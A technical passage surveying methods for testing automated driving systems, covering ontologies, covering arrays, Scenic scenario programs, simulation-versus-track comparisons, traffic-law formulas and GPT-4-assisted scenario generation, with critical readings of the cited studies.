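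An ontology also records how the terms relate to one another. *Ontology-based corner case scenario simulation for autonomous driving* (Guneshka, 2022) explains the parts of an ontology with everyday examples. "Woman" and "coat" are classes, and a particular woman is an individual. "Wears" is an object property, which links one individual to another. "Is 20 years old" is a data property, which links the woman to a number. Axioms are statements that always hold, for example that a car is a vehicle, or that a teenager is a person aged 13 to 19. A program called a reasoner draws conclusions from the axioms and looks for contradictions. If an axiom prevents anything from being both a pedestrian and a vehicle, and a tester enters a delivery robot as both, the reasoner reports an error.

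Reasoners can miss errors that matter for testing. Most ontologies treat a missing statement as unknown, whereas an ordinary database treats it as false. If an axiom requires every event to have a trigger and the tester forgets to enter one, the reasoner infers that one exists and reports no error, but the omission will cause problems in the simulator. An ontology also excludes only what its axioms forbid, so it allows a snowstorm at 35°C unless someone adds a rule against it.

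### Ten scenarios in CARLA

Bogdoll and colleagues based the ontology they published in 2022 on Guneshka's bachelor thesis. Their "master ontology" has 100 classes, 53 object properties, 44 data properties, 67 ready-made individuals and 683 axioms. Some classes correspond to the corner case levels in the taxonomy by Breitenstein and colleagues. The rest come from OpenSCENARIO, ASAM's file format for driving scenarios.

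An OpenSCENARIO file is structured like a stage script. It first sets the starting positions and speeds, then describes a story made up of acts. The acts contain manoeuvres, and the manoeuvres contain events. Each event has an action and a trigger that starts it. In one of the scenarios, for example, the trigger is the ego vehicle travelling a certain distance, and the action changes the weather to dense fog. The road layout usually comes from a separate file in a companion format, OpenDRIVE.

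Scenario designers write a short Python script with commands such as `newPedestrian` and `newFog`, and a generator produces a complete ontology for the scenario. This spares them from editing the ontology by hand, which Bogdoll and colleagues describe as slow, exhausting and error-prone. The fog scenario needed 27 new individuals in addition to the 67 ready-made ones. A second program converts the ontology into an OpenSCENARIO file, which runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

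Bogdoll and colleagues built eight scenarios this way, with ideas from research papers, dashcam videos and brainstorming sessions:

- a camera with a dead pixel
- sudden fog
- a vending machine that falls onto the road
- falling traffic signs
- a crowd of runners in front of the car
- a cyclist who makes unexpected manoeuvres in the opposite lane
- a close cut-in
- a pedestrian who suddenly runs out

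They made two more scenarios by merging some from this list, one with the cyclist and the runners and the other with the cyclist and the pedestrian. Scenarios can be merged automatically if they take place in the same environment.

None of the scenarios tested a driving system. The ego vehicle ran on autopilot, and Guneshka's thesis explicitly leaves its behaviour out of scope. CARLA's built-in autopilot steers by the simulator's record of where everything is, so fog or a dead pixel could not have affected its driving. The evaluation only checked that each simulation matched its description. It shows that a designer's script can be turned into a running scenario at every level of the taxonomy, but not whether these scenarios would make a real system fail. The designers could use only objects that CARLA already included, and they had to start the scripts for camera faults by hand.

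### Searching recordings for what experts describe

An ontology can also help to find corner cases that a camera has already recorded. In *A Semi-Automated Corner Case Detection and Evaluation Pipeline*, Tülleners, Moers and colleagues (2023) started with a spreadsheet in which experts had listed conditions they expected to cause trouble, along with the cause and the sensors affected. A script copied the rows into an ontology, and a person then added a precise description of each scene. The description of a traffic jam, for instance, was at least ten vehicles travelling in the same direction as a slow-moving ego vehicle. Once someone had matched the ontology's terms to a dataset's labels, another script could search the dataset for these scenes.

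Tülleners and colleagues searched for seven conditions in the validation part of nuScenes, a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore. The seven were glare from oncoming headlights at night, traffic jams, people in wheelchairs, traffic cones, the effect of rain on lidar, the effect of rain on radar, and radar reflections from the road. The search returned about 27% of the labelled objects, far too many for anything rare. Much of this was due to the rain. The dataset has no proper label for weather, only short comments such as "heavy rain" or "no rain", so every image in a scene with rain in its comment counted for both effects.

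Tülleners and colleagues then ran CenterFusion, a neural network that detects objects from camera and radar data. On average, it missed 57% of the objects that the search had returned. They had expected about 50%, given the network's modest overall score, so the experts' list seems to have picked out slightly harder objects at best. Even that is uncertain, because the overall score combines several kinds of error and is not a miss rate. The paper does not report the share of misses among the other 73% of objects, which would settle the matter. The miss count is also strict, since it includes any object whose centre the network placed more than 50 centimetres from the right spot.

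The most useful result was that the search found no wheelchair users. A developer who relied on this data would have had no evidence of how the network handles them, and an overall score would not have shown the gap.

### From an ontology to a covering array

Each scenario in the CARLA catalogue was one designer's idea, but an ontology can also be used to generate thousands of variants. Wotawa and Li described how to convert an ontology into an input model for testing in their 2018 paper *From Ontologies to Input Models for Combinatorial Testing*, one of several related papers that Bogdoll and colleagues cite. Roughly, each property that may vary becomes a column in a table of parameters, and its permitted values become the entries, with continuous ranges such as speed divided into a few steps. Axioms become constraints on which values may occur together.

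Suppose the night-time pedestrian scenario has ten parameters: time of day, weather, ego speed, clothing, background, type of pedestrian, movement, hiding places, oncoming traffic and the shape of the road. If each has four values, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one minute each, they would take two years to simulate.

A covering array is a much smaller set of tests. The tester chooses a number *t*, and for any *t* of the parameters, every combination of their values must occur in at least one test. With *t* = 2, this is called pairwise testing. The smallest interesting case has three parameters with two values each:

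| Test | Time | Jacket | Oncoming headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Light | No |
| 2 | Day | Dark | Yes |
| 3 | Night | Light | Yes |
| 4 | Night | Dark | No |

Any two of the three columns contain all four possible pairs of values, so these four tests cover every pair that the full set of eight would.

Two parameters with four values each have 4 × 4 = 16 possible pairs of values, and each test covers only one of them. Covering every pair for any two parameters therefore takes at least 16 tests, however many parameters there are, but 16 tests are enough only for up to five parameters. In a set of 16, each pair must occur exactly once, so no two tests can share values for more than one parameter. For each parameter, a given test shares its value with exactly three of the other 15 tests, and these must be different tests for each parameter. The other 15 tests form only five groups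 of three, so there can be at most five parameters.

Ten parameters therefore need at least 17 tests, and 28 are enough. A tester can construct the 28 by starting with the 16 tests for five parameters and duplicating each column. This covers every pair of values except those in which a column and its copy differ. They can differ in 4 × 3 = 12 ways, and 12 more tests can cover these for all five columns and their copies at once. Computer searches can find somewhat smaller sets, but the difference between 20 and 28 tests hardly matters to a tester who was facing a million runs.

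This calculation has to include the constraints from the start. If the types of pedestrian include a wheelchair user and the movements include running, some tests will combine the two unless a rule forbids it. Deleting such a test afterwards would also remove the 44 other pairs in it, some of which may not appear in any other test.

### What pairwise testing misses

The small table also shows the method's weakness. It contains night with a dark jacket, night with oncoming headlights, and a dark jacket with oncoming headlights, but it never combines all three, which is when a camera is most likely to lose the pedestrian.

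With ten parameters, the same gap is much larger. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten, each with 4³ = 64 combinations of values, for a total of 7,680. Each test covers 120 of these, so 28 tests cover at most 3,360, or 44%. If a failure depends on three particular values, the suite is more likely to miss it than to find it. Covering all combinations of three values takes at least 64 tests, and covering all combinations of four takes at least 256. These numbers are still small for a simulator, so a tester using one has little reason to stop at pairs, though a tester on a closed track may have to.

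Testers of ordinary software defend pairwise suites on the grounds that one or two settings are enough to trigger most faults. The argument is weaker for driving, because a crash like the one in the earlier glare example needs both a sensor problem and a dangerous traffic situation, and each may take two or three parameters to describe.

A higher *t* does not help with every kind of miss. A suite that tests only 30, 40, 50 and 60 km/h will miss a failure that occurs only between 43 and 46 km/h. One failure can also hide another. If the car hits a parked van after three seconds, the pedestrian who should step out after eight never does, but the pairs that involve her still count as covered. Every pair also has the same weight, so fog with a dark jacket counts as much as sunshine with an empty road.

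### The objections of labour and imagination

Critics of expert lists have two complaints: they take too much work, and they contain only what the experts could imagine.

Compiling a hazard list can take considerable work. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger put the effort behind CV-HAZOP at nine experts over one year, though presumably not full time. Their main answer is that the list is public, so others can add to it and need not repeat the work. Software can do some of the work that follows. AIT (2014), the Austrian institute where they worked, presented a tool chain that generates test images together with the correct answers. *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) describes classifiers that recognise listed hazards in raw recordings and preselect the images worth keeping.

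Language models may reduce the work of formalisation. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026), a paper on kitchen robots, three experts used a language model's drafts to add 92 safety axioms to an ontology in two working days, or about half an hour of expert time per axiom. Zhu's workshops took 20 minutes per condition without a language model, so it is not clear that the language model saved time, although an axiom is harder to write correctly than an entry in a grid.

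The complaint about imagination is harder to answer, and the people who make these lists mostly concede it. Zendel and colleagues say that their list is not final and should grow with experience from tests and systems in use. By 2023 it had over 1,000 entries, according to *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*. Zhu accepts that nobody can prove a list complete for an open world. She proposes judging whether the remaining risk is reasonably low, partly by how much of the ODD the analysed scenes cover. This is a sensible way to find omissions, such as a type of junction that no scene includes, but people also write the description of the ODD, so it may have gaps of its own.

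Guide words and grids make experts consider combinations they would have skipped, and a covering array includes tests of combinations that nobody considered. But none of these methods adds a parameter that nobody has listed, such as the load on the other car's roof in the motorway cut-in.

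## Scenario programs and a test carried from simulation to the track

Covering arrays suit scenarios that testers can write as a list of settings, such as a dark jacket, a wet road and 50 km/h, but they are awkward for behaviour that depends on what the system under test does. Suppose a tester wants a parked car to pull out just as the ego vehicle reaches it. She can't set the time in advance because she doesn't know how fast the system will drive. She needs to give the simulator an instruction to follow during the run, such as "wait until the ego vehicle is 20 metres away, then go". Several groups have designed programming languages for writing such instructions.

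### A badly parked car in Scenic

One of these languages is the open-source Scenic. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) introduce it in *Scenic* with the example of a badly parked car that pulls into the road as another car approaches. The program below adapts their example, with illustrative numbers.

```
behavior PullOut(gap):
    while (distance from self to ego) > gap:
        wait
    do FollowLaneBehavior()

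ego = Car
spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb
tilt = Uniform(-1, 1) * Range(10, 20) deg
parked = Car left of spot by 0.5,
    facing tilt relative to roadDirection,
    with behavior PullOut(Range(10, 25))

require (distance from ego to intersection) > 40
```

The program defines a probability distribution over scenes and over what the other road users do in them. Each time the tester runs it, Scenic produces one concrete scenario by drawing a point on the kerb, an angle to the left or right, and a distance at which the parked car sets off. In the terms used earlier, the program is a logical scenario with probabilities and instructions added.

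The expert's knowledge of traffic is spread over several lines. The words `on visible curb` specify the place, and the half-metre gap and the angle of 10 to 20 degrees describe bad parking. The behaviour at the top makes the situation dangerous by having the driver move off late, and the range of 10 to 25 metres determines how late. In an earlier example, a car at 50 km/h needed 30 metres to stop, so a system driving at that speed has to swerve or rely on the other car accelerating out of its way. If the expert wrote `Range(40, 80)` instead, the test would be much easier but could still have the same name.

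`Range` also gives every value the same probability, which is rarely true of real traffic. Scenic accepts other distributions, including ones learned from recorded data. A crude distribution is good enough for finding failures, since it only determines where most of the tests go. The choice of distribution matters a great deal for estimating how often the system would fail on real roads.

These lines rely on knowledge encoded in a library. It defines `Car` and `FollowLaneBehavior`, including how wide cars are and how drivers keep to a lane. Scenic also requires objects to lie inside the simulated area, not overlap, and be visible from the ego vehicle. Fremont and colleagues point out that without such rules, a program that placed a dozen cars at random would produce cars facing backwards or standing inside one another. The tester can switch off the visibility rule for a particular object,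 and would have to for a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

The last line is the tester's own constraint. If the ego vehicle starts within 40 metres of a junction, Scenic discards the scene and draws another. Where it can, Scenic works out beforehand which parts of the map cannot satisfy the constraints and skips them.

A constraint can also apply to a whole run. If the tester writes `require always`, Scenic discards any simulation that breaks the condition at any moment. This can keep a second pedestrian out of the way, but it is unsuitable for safety rules. If the tester required the two cars never to touch, Scenic would discard every run in which they collided, and the results would show no collisions.

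Experts can also start from a single known failure. The command `mutate` turns one scenario into many near-copies by adding random noise to an object's position and heading. Fremont and colleagues started from one image that a car-detection network had misread, varied it in several ways, and traced the error to a gap in the training data. Replacing part of that data then improved the network's results on its original test set.

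Scenic is still in use. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems, uses it to write short programs that each describe many scenarios by giving ranges for values such as the ego vehicle's target speed and braking force.

### Two other scenario languages

Tang, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, in *Augmenting Scenario Description Languages for Intelligence Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, identify three scenario languages as widely used: Scenic, ASAM's OpenSCENARIO, and their own language from WMG, a department of the University of Warwick.

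The OpenSCENARIO files in the CARLA catalogue described earlier use XML, which is easy for programs to read but tedious for people to write. ASAM's newer OpenSCENARIO DSL (domain-specific language) is closer to a programming language. The expert arranges phases in sequence or in parallel, such as driving alongside and then cutting in, and attaches conditions to them. A tool then looks for values that satisfy all the conditions. She can specify an outcome, such as the other car finishing its lane change 10 to 20 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, and have the tool work out where that car must start. In Scenic, it is more natural to describe the start and the behaviour and see what happens. The conditions in OpenSCENARIO DSL define which values are permitted, while a Scenic program also makes some permitted values more probable than others.

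A scenario in the WMG language looks like a form filled out in English. In Tang and colleagues' example, a car starts 50 metres ahead of the ego vehicle in the next lane. When the ego vehicle closes the gap to less than 30 metres, the car cuts in and a pedestrian steps into the road at the same moment. The road users' starting distances and speeds are written as ranges, even when both ends are the same ("8 to 8"), so an expert can widen a concrete scenario into a logical one by editing the ends. The text describes manoeuvres and leaves the exact paths to the simulator, which makes it easy to read and reuse but means that two simulators may produce different cut-ins from the same text. A shared database called Safety Pool contains a quarter of a million scenarios that use the language.

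An expert can still write something odd in a language of this kind. In the WMG example, the pedestrian crosses at "5 to 5" in a phase called "walk". If that speed is in metres per second, like the speed limit in the same example, the pedestrian is running at 18 km/h.

### "Always more than 2.5 metres away"

The tester writes the pass criterion separately from the Scenic program, using a companion toolkit called VerifAI and temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. In a process called falsification, VerifAI draws concrete scenarios from the Scenic program, runs them in a simulator, and checks each recording for violations of the criterion.

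Temporal logic adds a few operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not". **G** ("globally") means that a condition holds at every moment, and **F** ("finally") that it holds at some moment. If *d* is the distance between the ego vehicle and a pedestrian, the requirement that the vehicle should always stay more than 2.5 metres away is

**G**(*d* > 2.5 m).

A run either meets this requirement or breaks it, but the recording also shows by how much. The robustness value *ρ* measures this margin. For this requirement, it is the smallest distance at any time *t* in the run, minus the limit:

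*ρ* = min *d*(*t*) − 2.5 m.

If the car comes within 3.1 metres, *ρ* is 0.6 and the run passes. If it comes within 1.9 metres, *ρ* is −0.6 and the run fails. The number makes automated search possible because a program can use it to compare runs that passed. A run with *ρ* = 0.1 came closer to failing than one with *ρ* = 6.

Robustness values for longer requirements follow from simple rules. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts. Suppose the tester adds that the car must eventually drive more than 30 metres:

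**G**(*d* > 2.5 m) ∧ **F**(*s* > 30 m),

where *s* is the distance driven so far. A car that never moves and stays 20 metres from the pedestrian scores 17.5 on the first part and −30 on the second. Its robustness is −30, so it can't pass by staying parked. The drawback is that the formula treats a metre of progress as equal to a metre of clearance. If one part were in seconds or degrees, the comparison would depend on the choice of units, so testers usually have to rescale the parts.

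A distance limit also ignores speed. A car that creeps forward and stops 2 metres from the pedestrian fails with a score of −0.5, while one that drives past her at 50 km/h with 2.6 metres to spare passes with +0.1, even though the second car is probably more dangerous.

A negative value also doesn't show which part of the system went wrong. Tang and colleagues note that a perception error in one image can lead to a collision half a minute later. They propose adding requirements for the steps in between. In a test where another car cuts in, for example, the system would have 0.2 seconds from the start to detect that car and another 0.1 seconds to recognise it as a vehicle. This would make diagnosis much easier, but the tester needs access to the system's internal messages, which outsiders testing a commercial vehicle seldom have.

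### A hesitant pedestrian and a right turn

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont and colleagues used Scenic and VerifAI to choose tests for a real car. The car ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses in front of it, hesitates partway and then walks on.

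A hesitating pedestrian is a good choice of scenario because hesitation is ordinary human behaviour, yet it makes it hard for software to predict where someone will be in two seconds. The Scenic program had three parameters: when the pedestrian sets off, how far she walks before stopping, and how long she stands there. The requirement was the same as above, that the car always stay more than 2.5 metres away from her.

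The researchers ran 1,294 tests in the LGSVL simulator, and about 2% of them, or roughly 26, were unsafe. They then picked seven concrete scenarios, some unsafe in simulation and some safe, and staged them in 23 runs on a test track with a dummy as the pedestrian. The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval for the unsafe share, calculated from the counts.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track | Share | 95% interval |
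|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 24–91% |
| Safe | 15 | 1 | 6.7% | 0.2–32% |

In one of the five unsafe runs in the first row, the car hit the dummy.

The researchers attributed one of the six unsafe runs on the track to perception, one to prediction and four to planning. So in most of them, the software had usable information about the pedestrian but still chose a bad path or speed. This diagnosis is arguably more useful to a developer than the failure count, and it was possible because Apollo is open source and its internal messages can be recorded.

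Repeated runs of the same concrete scenario did not all have the same result. Small differences in timing can explain much of this, because the tester can control what the dummy does but not when the system pulls away. A car turning at 18 km/h covers 2.5 metres in half a second, so setting off half a second late can change its distance from the pedestrian by as much as the whole safety limit.

Labour limits how often a tester can repeat such runs. Each time, people have to put the car and the dummy back in place, keep the area clear and check that the dummy moved when it should have. The group ran 56 simulations for every run on the track. The method is useful in practice because it helps a team choose which runs to do when it can do only a couple of dozen on the track.

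### How much 23 runs can support

The intervals in the table are wide. For 5 unsafe runs out of 8, the lower limit of 24% is the failure rate at which 5 or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit of 91% is the rate at which 5 or fewer would. So a scenario that failed in simulation might fail on the track in anywhere from about a quarter to nine-tenths of runs. The result in the other row is usually reported as 14 safe runs out of 15, or 93%, with an interval of 68% to 99.8%.

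The simulations carried some information about the track. If they had carried none, the chance of at least five of the six unsafe runs falling among those eight would be 868 in 100,947, or 0.9%. But this treats the 23 runs as independent, when they came from only seven concrete scenarios and runs of the same scenario have a lot in common. If each scenario counts once, even a perfect match between simulation and track, which this was not, would have at least a 1 in 35 chance of occurring by luck, because there are at most 35 ways to choose a given number of unsafe scenarios from seven.

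Combining the two rows suggests a bigger problem, which is that most of the real failures could be among the scenarios that were safe in simulation. If 1,000 concrete scenarios were drawn from the same program and each was staged once on the track, about 20 would be unsafe in simulation, and at 62.5%, 12 or 13 of these would also be unsafe on the track. The other 980 would be safe in simulation, but at 1 in 15, about 65 of them would be unsafe on the track. The figure of 65 is too high if the safe scenarios chosen for the track came closer to being unsafe than most. The interval for that rate, 0.2% to 32%, allows anything from 2 failures to 313, so the experiment cannot show whether simulation would find most of the dangerous cases or miss most of them.

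The study also covers only one scenario at one junction, with software from 2019. It does not show how often simulated failures of today's systems would recur on a track, or whether the result would hold for a motorway cut-in or a pedestrian in fog.

The researchers also did not compare their choices with tests chosen by hand. An experienced test engineer might well have thought of a pedestrian who stops halfway and guessed that the worst moment is when the car has just begun to turn. To show that the 1,294 simulations were worth running, someone would have to give such an engineer the same number of track runs as the researchers used and count the failures she finds. The study supports a more modest claim, that an expert's short program led to a handful of tests that made a real car misbehave, and that failures were more common where the simulator had predicted them.

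### Later comparisons with real vehicles

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests, which researchers call the reality gap. A simulator that is easier than reality gives false confidence because it misses failures that the real system has, while a harder one gives false alarms. About three quarters of the studies propose ways to narrow the gap, for instance with more realistic images. Only 61 report more than one kind of measurement, such as both what the sensors pick up and what the car then does. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues warn that a smaller visual difference does not by itself mean that the same runs will fail in simulated and physical tests.

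*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) made a direct comparison using a small model car on indoor tracks. It tested a single neural network that steers from camera images and a modular system that finds obstacles with a lidar-like depth sensor. Each system had to stay on the track and avoid two obstacles in an easy layout, a hard layout with an obstacle on a bend, and a second room that the camera network had not seen in training.

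Besides pure simulation and fully real runs, they tried two mixtures. In the vehicle-in-the-loop setup, the real car drives on the real floor but receives simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, it receives its own sensor data with virtual objects added. The table gives the runs that ended in a collision or off the track.

| System and layout | Real | Pure simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
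|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tried | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tried | 0 of 3 |

Pure simulation did not reproduce any of the seven real failures under the same conditions. All five simulated failures were in a layout that the real car completed every time.

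The likely cause was perception. When the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles in the hard layout, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and on the real floor, and the average difference between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25. The simulator also modelled the car poorly, since the same left-hand steering commands produced a circle with little more than half the real radius. The vehicle-in-the-loop setup removed almost all of that error but still gave the wrong result for the camera network in all five hard runs.

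These results come from a toy-sized car, a basic simulator and a handful of layouts. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators, though the problems may be larger or smaller. That seems reasonable for perception, which depends on how closely artificial images resemble real ones, because better simulators produce more realistic images.

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) reports a less discouraging result from a physical robot. The researchers disturbed the robot's neural network in many ways, both in simulation and in reality. Simulation predicted 67% of the physical failures, but 28 disturbances that had looked harmless in simulation sent the real robot out of bounds. The researchers conclude that a simulated failure is worth following up, but that a clean simulated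 run proves little. The Apollo experiment offers limited support for the same conclusion.

There is still little evidence from full-size vehicles. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a generator that writes Scenic programs and rebuilt two of its scenarios on a closed road. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstruction, and in the other, a scooter accelerated towards a car turning left. They ran each scenario 15 times with an automated vehicle at reduced speed. The vehicle reacted too late to the pedestrian in 11 runs and did not change course for the scooter in 9.

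Those failure rates are high, but Liu and colleagues overstate the result when they treat them as definitive proof that their generator finds physical risks. They do not disclose the vehicle, and the collisions in simulation involved different driving software, so no single system failed both in simulation and on the track. They also report no easy runs for comparison, such as runs with a pedestrian in plain view, so the 11 failures could have come from a vehicle that reacts late to every pedestrian.

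*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware, an open-source driving system, by a team at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. The team ran the same software first in a simulated copy of the track and then in a real Lincoln on the track itself, with virtual traffic in both cases. The Lincoln had several kinds of crash with the virtual cars, which the team describes as consistent with the simulations. In one, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still "hit" it. The paper gives no count of track crashes, so readers can't work out what share of the simulated failures recurred. The team also bypassed perception by giving Autoware the exact position of every other vehicle. The test therefore provides some evidence about planning and the car's physical response,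 but none about perception, which caused the trouble in the model car.

The same team tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 in ten cases with a dummy car and a dummy child, and it passed them all. This provides no evidence about the reality gap, because they had not simulated the Tesla. It isn't strong evidence of safety either, since a system that failed 26% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of passing ten in a row.

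Testers can check part of a simulated failure without a track. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) uses a Scenic program as a search query. Its algorithm searches recordings of real drives with labelled objects and returns the stretches that match the scenario. The tester then runs the system on the sensor data from those stretches. If a network misses half-hidden pedestrians in simulation, she can see whether it also misses them in real images. If the search returns nothing, she learns that the dataset does not contain the situation, as Tülleners and colleagues did with wheelchair users.

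A recording does not change in response to the system under test, though. If the system brakes earlier than the human driver did, the next image still shows the road from the human's position. A tester can use a recording to confirm that the network overlooks a real pedestrian, but still needs a car and a dummy to find out whether the car would have hit the pedestrian.

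## Tests written from traffic law, crash reports and language models

Testers can draw scenarios from existing texts as well as inventing them, as researchers did with the hesitant pedestrian and the badly parked car. Traffic law sets out what drivers must do, police reports describe how crashes began, and language models have learned from a great deal of both. Laws and reports are written for human readers, so someone has to convert them into scenarios that a simulator can run, with pass criteria that a program can apply.

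### A red light as a formula

A car that drove through every red light at an empty junction would pass a test that only forbids contact. Zhou, Sun and colleagues, in *Specification-based Autonomous Driving System Testing*, introduced AVUnit, a toolkit that lets testers write stricter criteria in temporal logic. One of their examples is a rule for red lights. In simplified notation, it is

**G**(red ∧ near → (*v* = 0 **U** green)).

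Here *v* is the ego vehicle's speed, and "near" means within a chosen distance of the junction. The operator **U** ("until") requires the first condition to hold until the second does. So whenever the light is red and the car is near the junction, the car must stand still until the light turns green.

Taken literally, this rule is stricter than the standard a driving examiner would apply. If "near" means within three metres, a car still rolling at 5 km/h when it comes that close fails, even if it stops a metre short of the line. The rule also applies to only one place, because the tester has to identify the particular traffic light and its distance from the edge of the junction.

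Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *LawBreaker*, dealt with the second problem by describing the road from the driver's seat. Their language has terms such as "the traffic light ahead", so one formula works at any junction on any map. They used it to write out China's road traffic regulations, including Article 38 on traffic lights. Its main red-light clause becomes

**G**(red ∧ near ∧ ¬right → **F**[0,3](*v* < 0.5 km/h)).

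"Near" now means within 2 units of distance, presumably metres, and "right" means that the car is turning right. **F**[0,3] gives the car three time steps to slow almost to a standstill. A car that reaches the zone at 6 km/h and slows to 0.3 km/h two steps later would pass. Sun and colleagues chose these numbers, which are not in the regulations, and point out that most traffic laws leave such details to common sense.

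The exception for right turns was harder to translate. Article 38 allows a car to turn right on red if it does not hinder other vehicles or pedestrians. In the formula, a right-turning car with nobody in its way *must* be moving within two time steps, so a car that waits for green violates the formula, although the law allows it to wait. The formula also fails to forbid the turn when a pedestrian with priority is crossing. Neither clause applies to the right-turning car in that case, so it could drive into the pedestrian's path without violating the red-light rule as printed. Both mistakes are easy to fix, but someone who knows the law has to read the formula closely to notice them.

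Sun and colleagues found 60 relevant rules in the regulations and could express 57 of them. The other three, such as a duty to obey the instructions of ferry staff, were too vague. The team could test only 24 rules. Most of the others needed something the simulator's maps lacked, such as railway crossings or traffic lights with arrows. The team could not test any of the 12 motorway rules.

### The rules that Apollo broke

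Testing a traffic rule requires a situation where the rule applies, such as a red light, as well as a formula for judging the drive. Sun and colleagues used three scenarios: a T-junction with traffic lights, a road with slow and stationary vehicles to overtake, and a crossroads with lights and oncoming traffic. A program then varied the weather, the time of day and the other vehicles' positions and speeds, favouring versions in which the car came close to breaking a rule. The team tested Apollo 5.0 and 6.0, which received the true positions of other road users instead of having to perceive them.

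Apollo 6.0 broke 14 of the 24 rules, and Apollo 5.0 broke 12 of the same 14. The broken rules concern traffic lights, lane changes, overtaking, speed in bad weather, and the use of lights and indicators. In one test, the car had reached the stop line when the light turned yellow. It hesitated and then crossed on red, which a tester looking only for collisions would have missed. In another test, the car had room to stop at a yellow light but sped through and crashed.

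Some of the 14 are less serious than "lawbreaking" suggests. Because the formulas turn permissions into obligations, a car that sits at a green light counts as breaking the law. The testers also had no access to Apollo's fog lights or hazard lights, which may explain why both versions broke the rule on warning signals.

Of about 10,000 tests, 173 included both a rule violation and an accident. Sun and colleagues say the violations caused these accidents, but they counted every test that had both, so a car could have had the wrong lights on and crashed for an unrelated reason.

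The search for violations found only slightly more of them than random changes to the same scenarios did. Sun and colleagues listed 82 ways to break the rules. Their search found an average of 16 to 25 of these per run, depending on the scenario and the version of Apollo, while random changes found 15 to 24. Most of the credit for these findings should therefore go to the people who wrote the scenarios and the formulas.

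Zhou and colleagues never tested their own red-light rule. Their AVUnit experiments, which also used Apollo without its perception software, checked only whether the car stayed at least half a metre from other vehicles and reached its destination. They reported 19 kinds of problem, many of them in lane changes. In one clearly illegal case, the car overtook on the wrong side of the road even though the next lane in its own direction was empty. Zhou and colleagues had to review each failed run by hand to find the cause, and often the cause was not Apollo. In one batch at a junction with stop signs, 100 runs failed, but Apollo was at fault in only 29. In some of the others, another vehicle was occupying the destination.

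### A language model as translator

Writing out a legal code by hand is slow, but language models can do some of the work. They can convert text that people wrote into a scenario, or they can propose the hazard themselves instead of relying on an expert.

Deng, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *TARGET*, used GPT-4 as a translator for the Texas Driver Handbook. They first designed a short form with slots for the environment, the road, the road users and the behaviour that the law requires. One rule in the handbook concerns a driver on a street that ends at a through street, who must stop and let the traffic on the through street go first. Filled in by hand for illustration, the form might look like this:

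| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| Environment | Daytime |
| Road | Intersection |
| Ego vehicle | Car; turns left; behind the intersection |
| Other road user | Car; goes forward; left of the intersection |
| Required behaviour | Yield |

TARGET then works in five steps.

1. GPT-4 receives the definition of the form, the lists of permitted entries, one worked example and the rule. It fills in a draft.
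2. GPT-4 compares its draft with the rule and corrects any inconsistencies.
3. GPT-4 replaces its own wording with the closest permitted entry, for example "go forward" for "go straight". If nothing on the list is close, it keeps its own wording.
4. An ordinary program looks for a suitable place on a simulator map. It first picks out routes with the right kind of road and signs, then looks for one that fits the ego vehicle and has a matching route nearby for the other road user. If there is none, it reports that this map cannot host the scenario.
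5. During the run, a monitor checks whether the ego vehicle broke the rule, hit anything or failed to arrive within 60 seconds.

Deng and colleagues took 98 rules from the handbook, leaving out those that relied on pictures or concerned parking. They filled in the form for each rule themselves and compared GPT-4's answers with their own. After the first step, GPT-4 had every slot right for 71 rules. The second step, which asked the model to check its own reading of the law, raised this only to 73. The third, which tidied up vocabulary, raised it to 90. A person could quickly spot the kinds of errors that remained. GPT-4 sometimes confused what a car was doing with what it ought to do, or wrote that the intersection was in front of the car in a slot that should have placed the car behind the intersection.

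### Validity and violations in TARGET

The simulator was a bigger obstacle than the language. Even after Deng and colleagues added road signs and railway tracks to CARLA, it could stage only 54 of the 98 rules. These rules produced 217 scenarios on eight maps, and 90% of the scenarios ran without errors.

Deng and colleagues checked whether the scenarios matched the law by showing videos of 75 of them to software engineering students, in classes of 10 to 35. For 50 scenarios, no student gave a rating below "partially match", and the students judged 23 of these a complete match. Deng and colleagues take this as evidence that TARGET generates accurate scenarios, but the other 25, a third of the total, each got at least one lower rating. The researchers attribute the poorer ratings mainly to CARLA, where wet roads looked more like shadows and the map data labelled most broken lines as solid.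 The language model didn't cause those problems, but a tester still ends up with a scenario that doesn't show what the rule describes.

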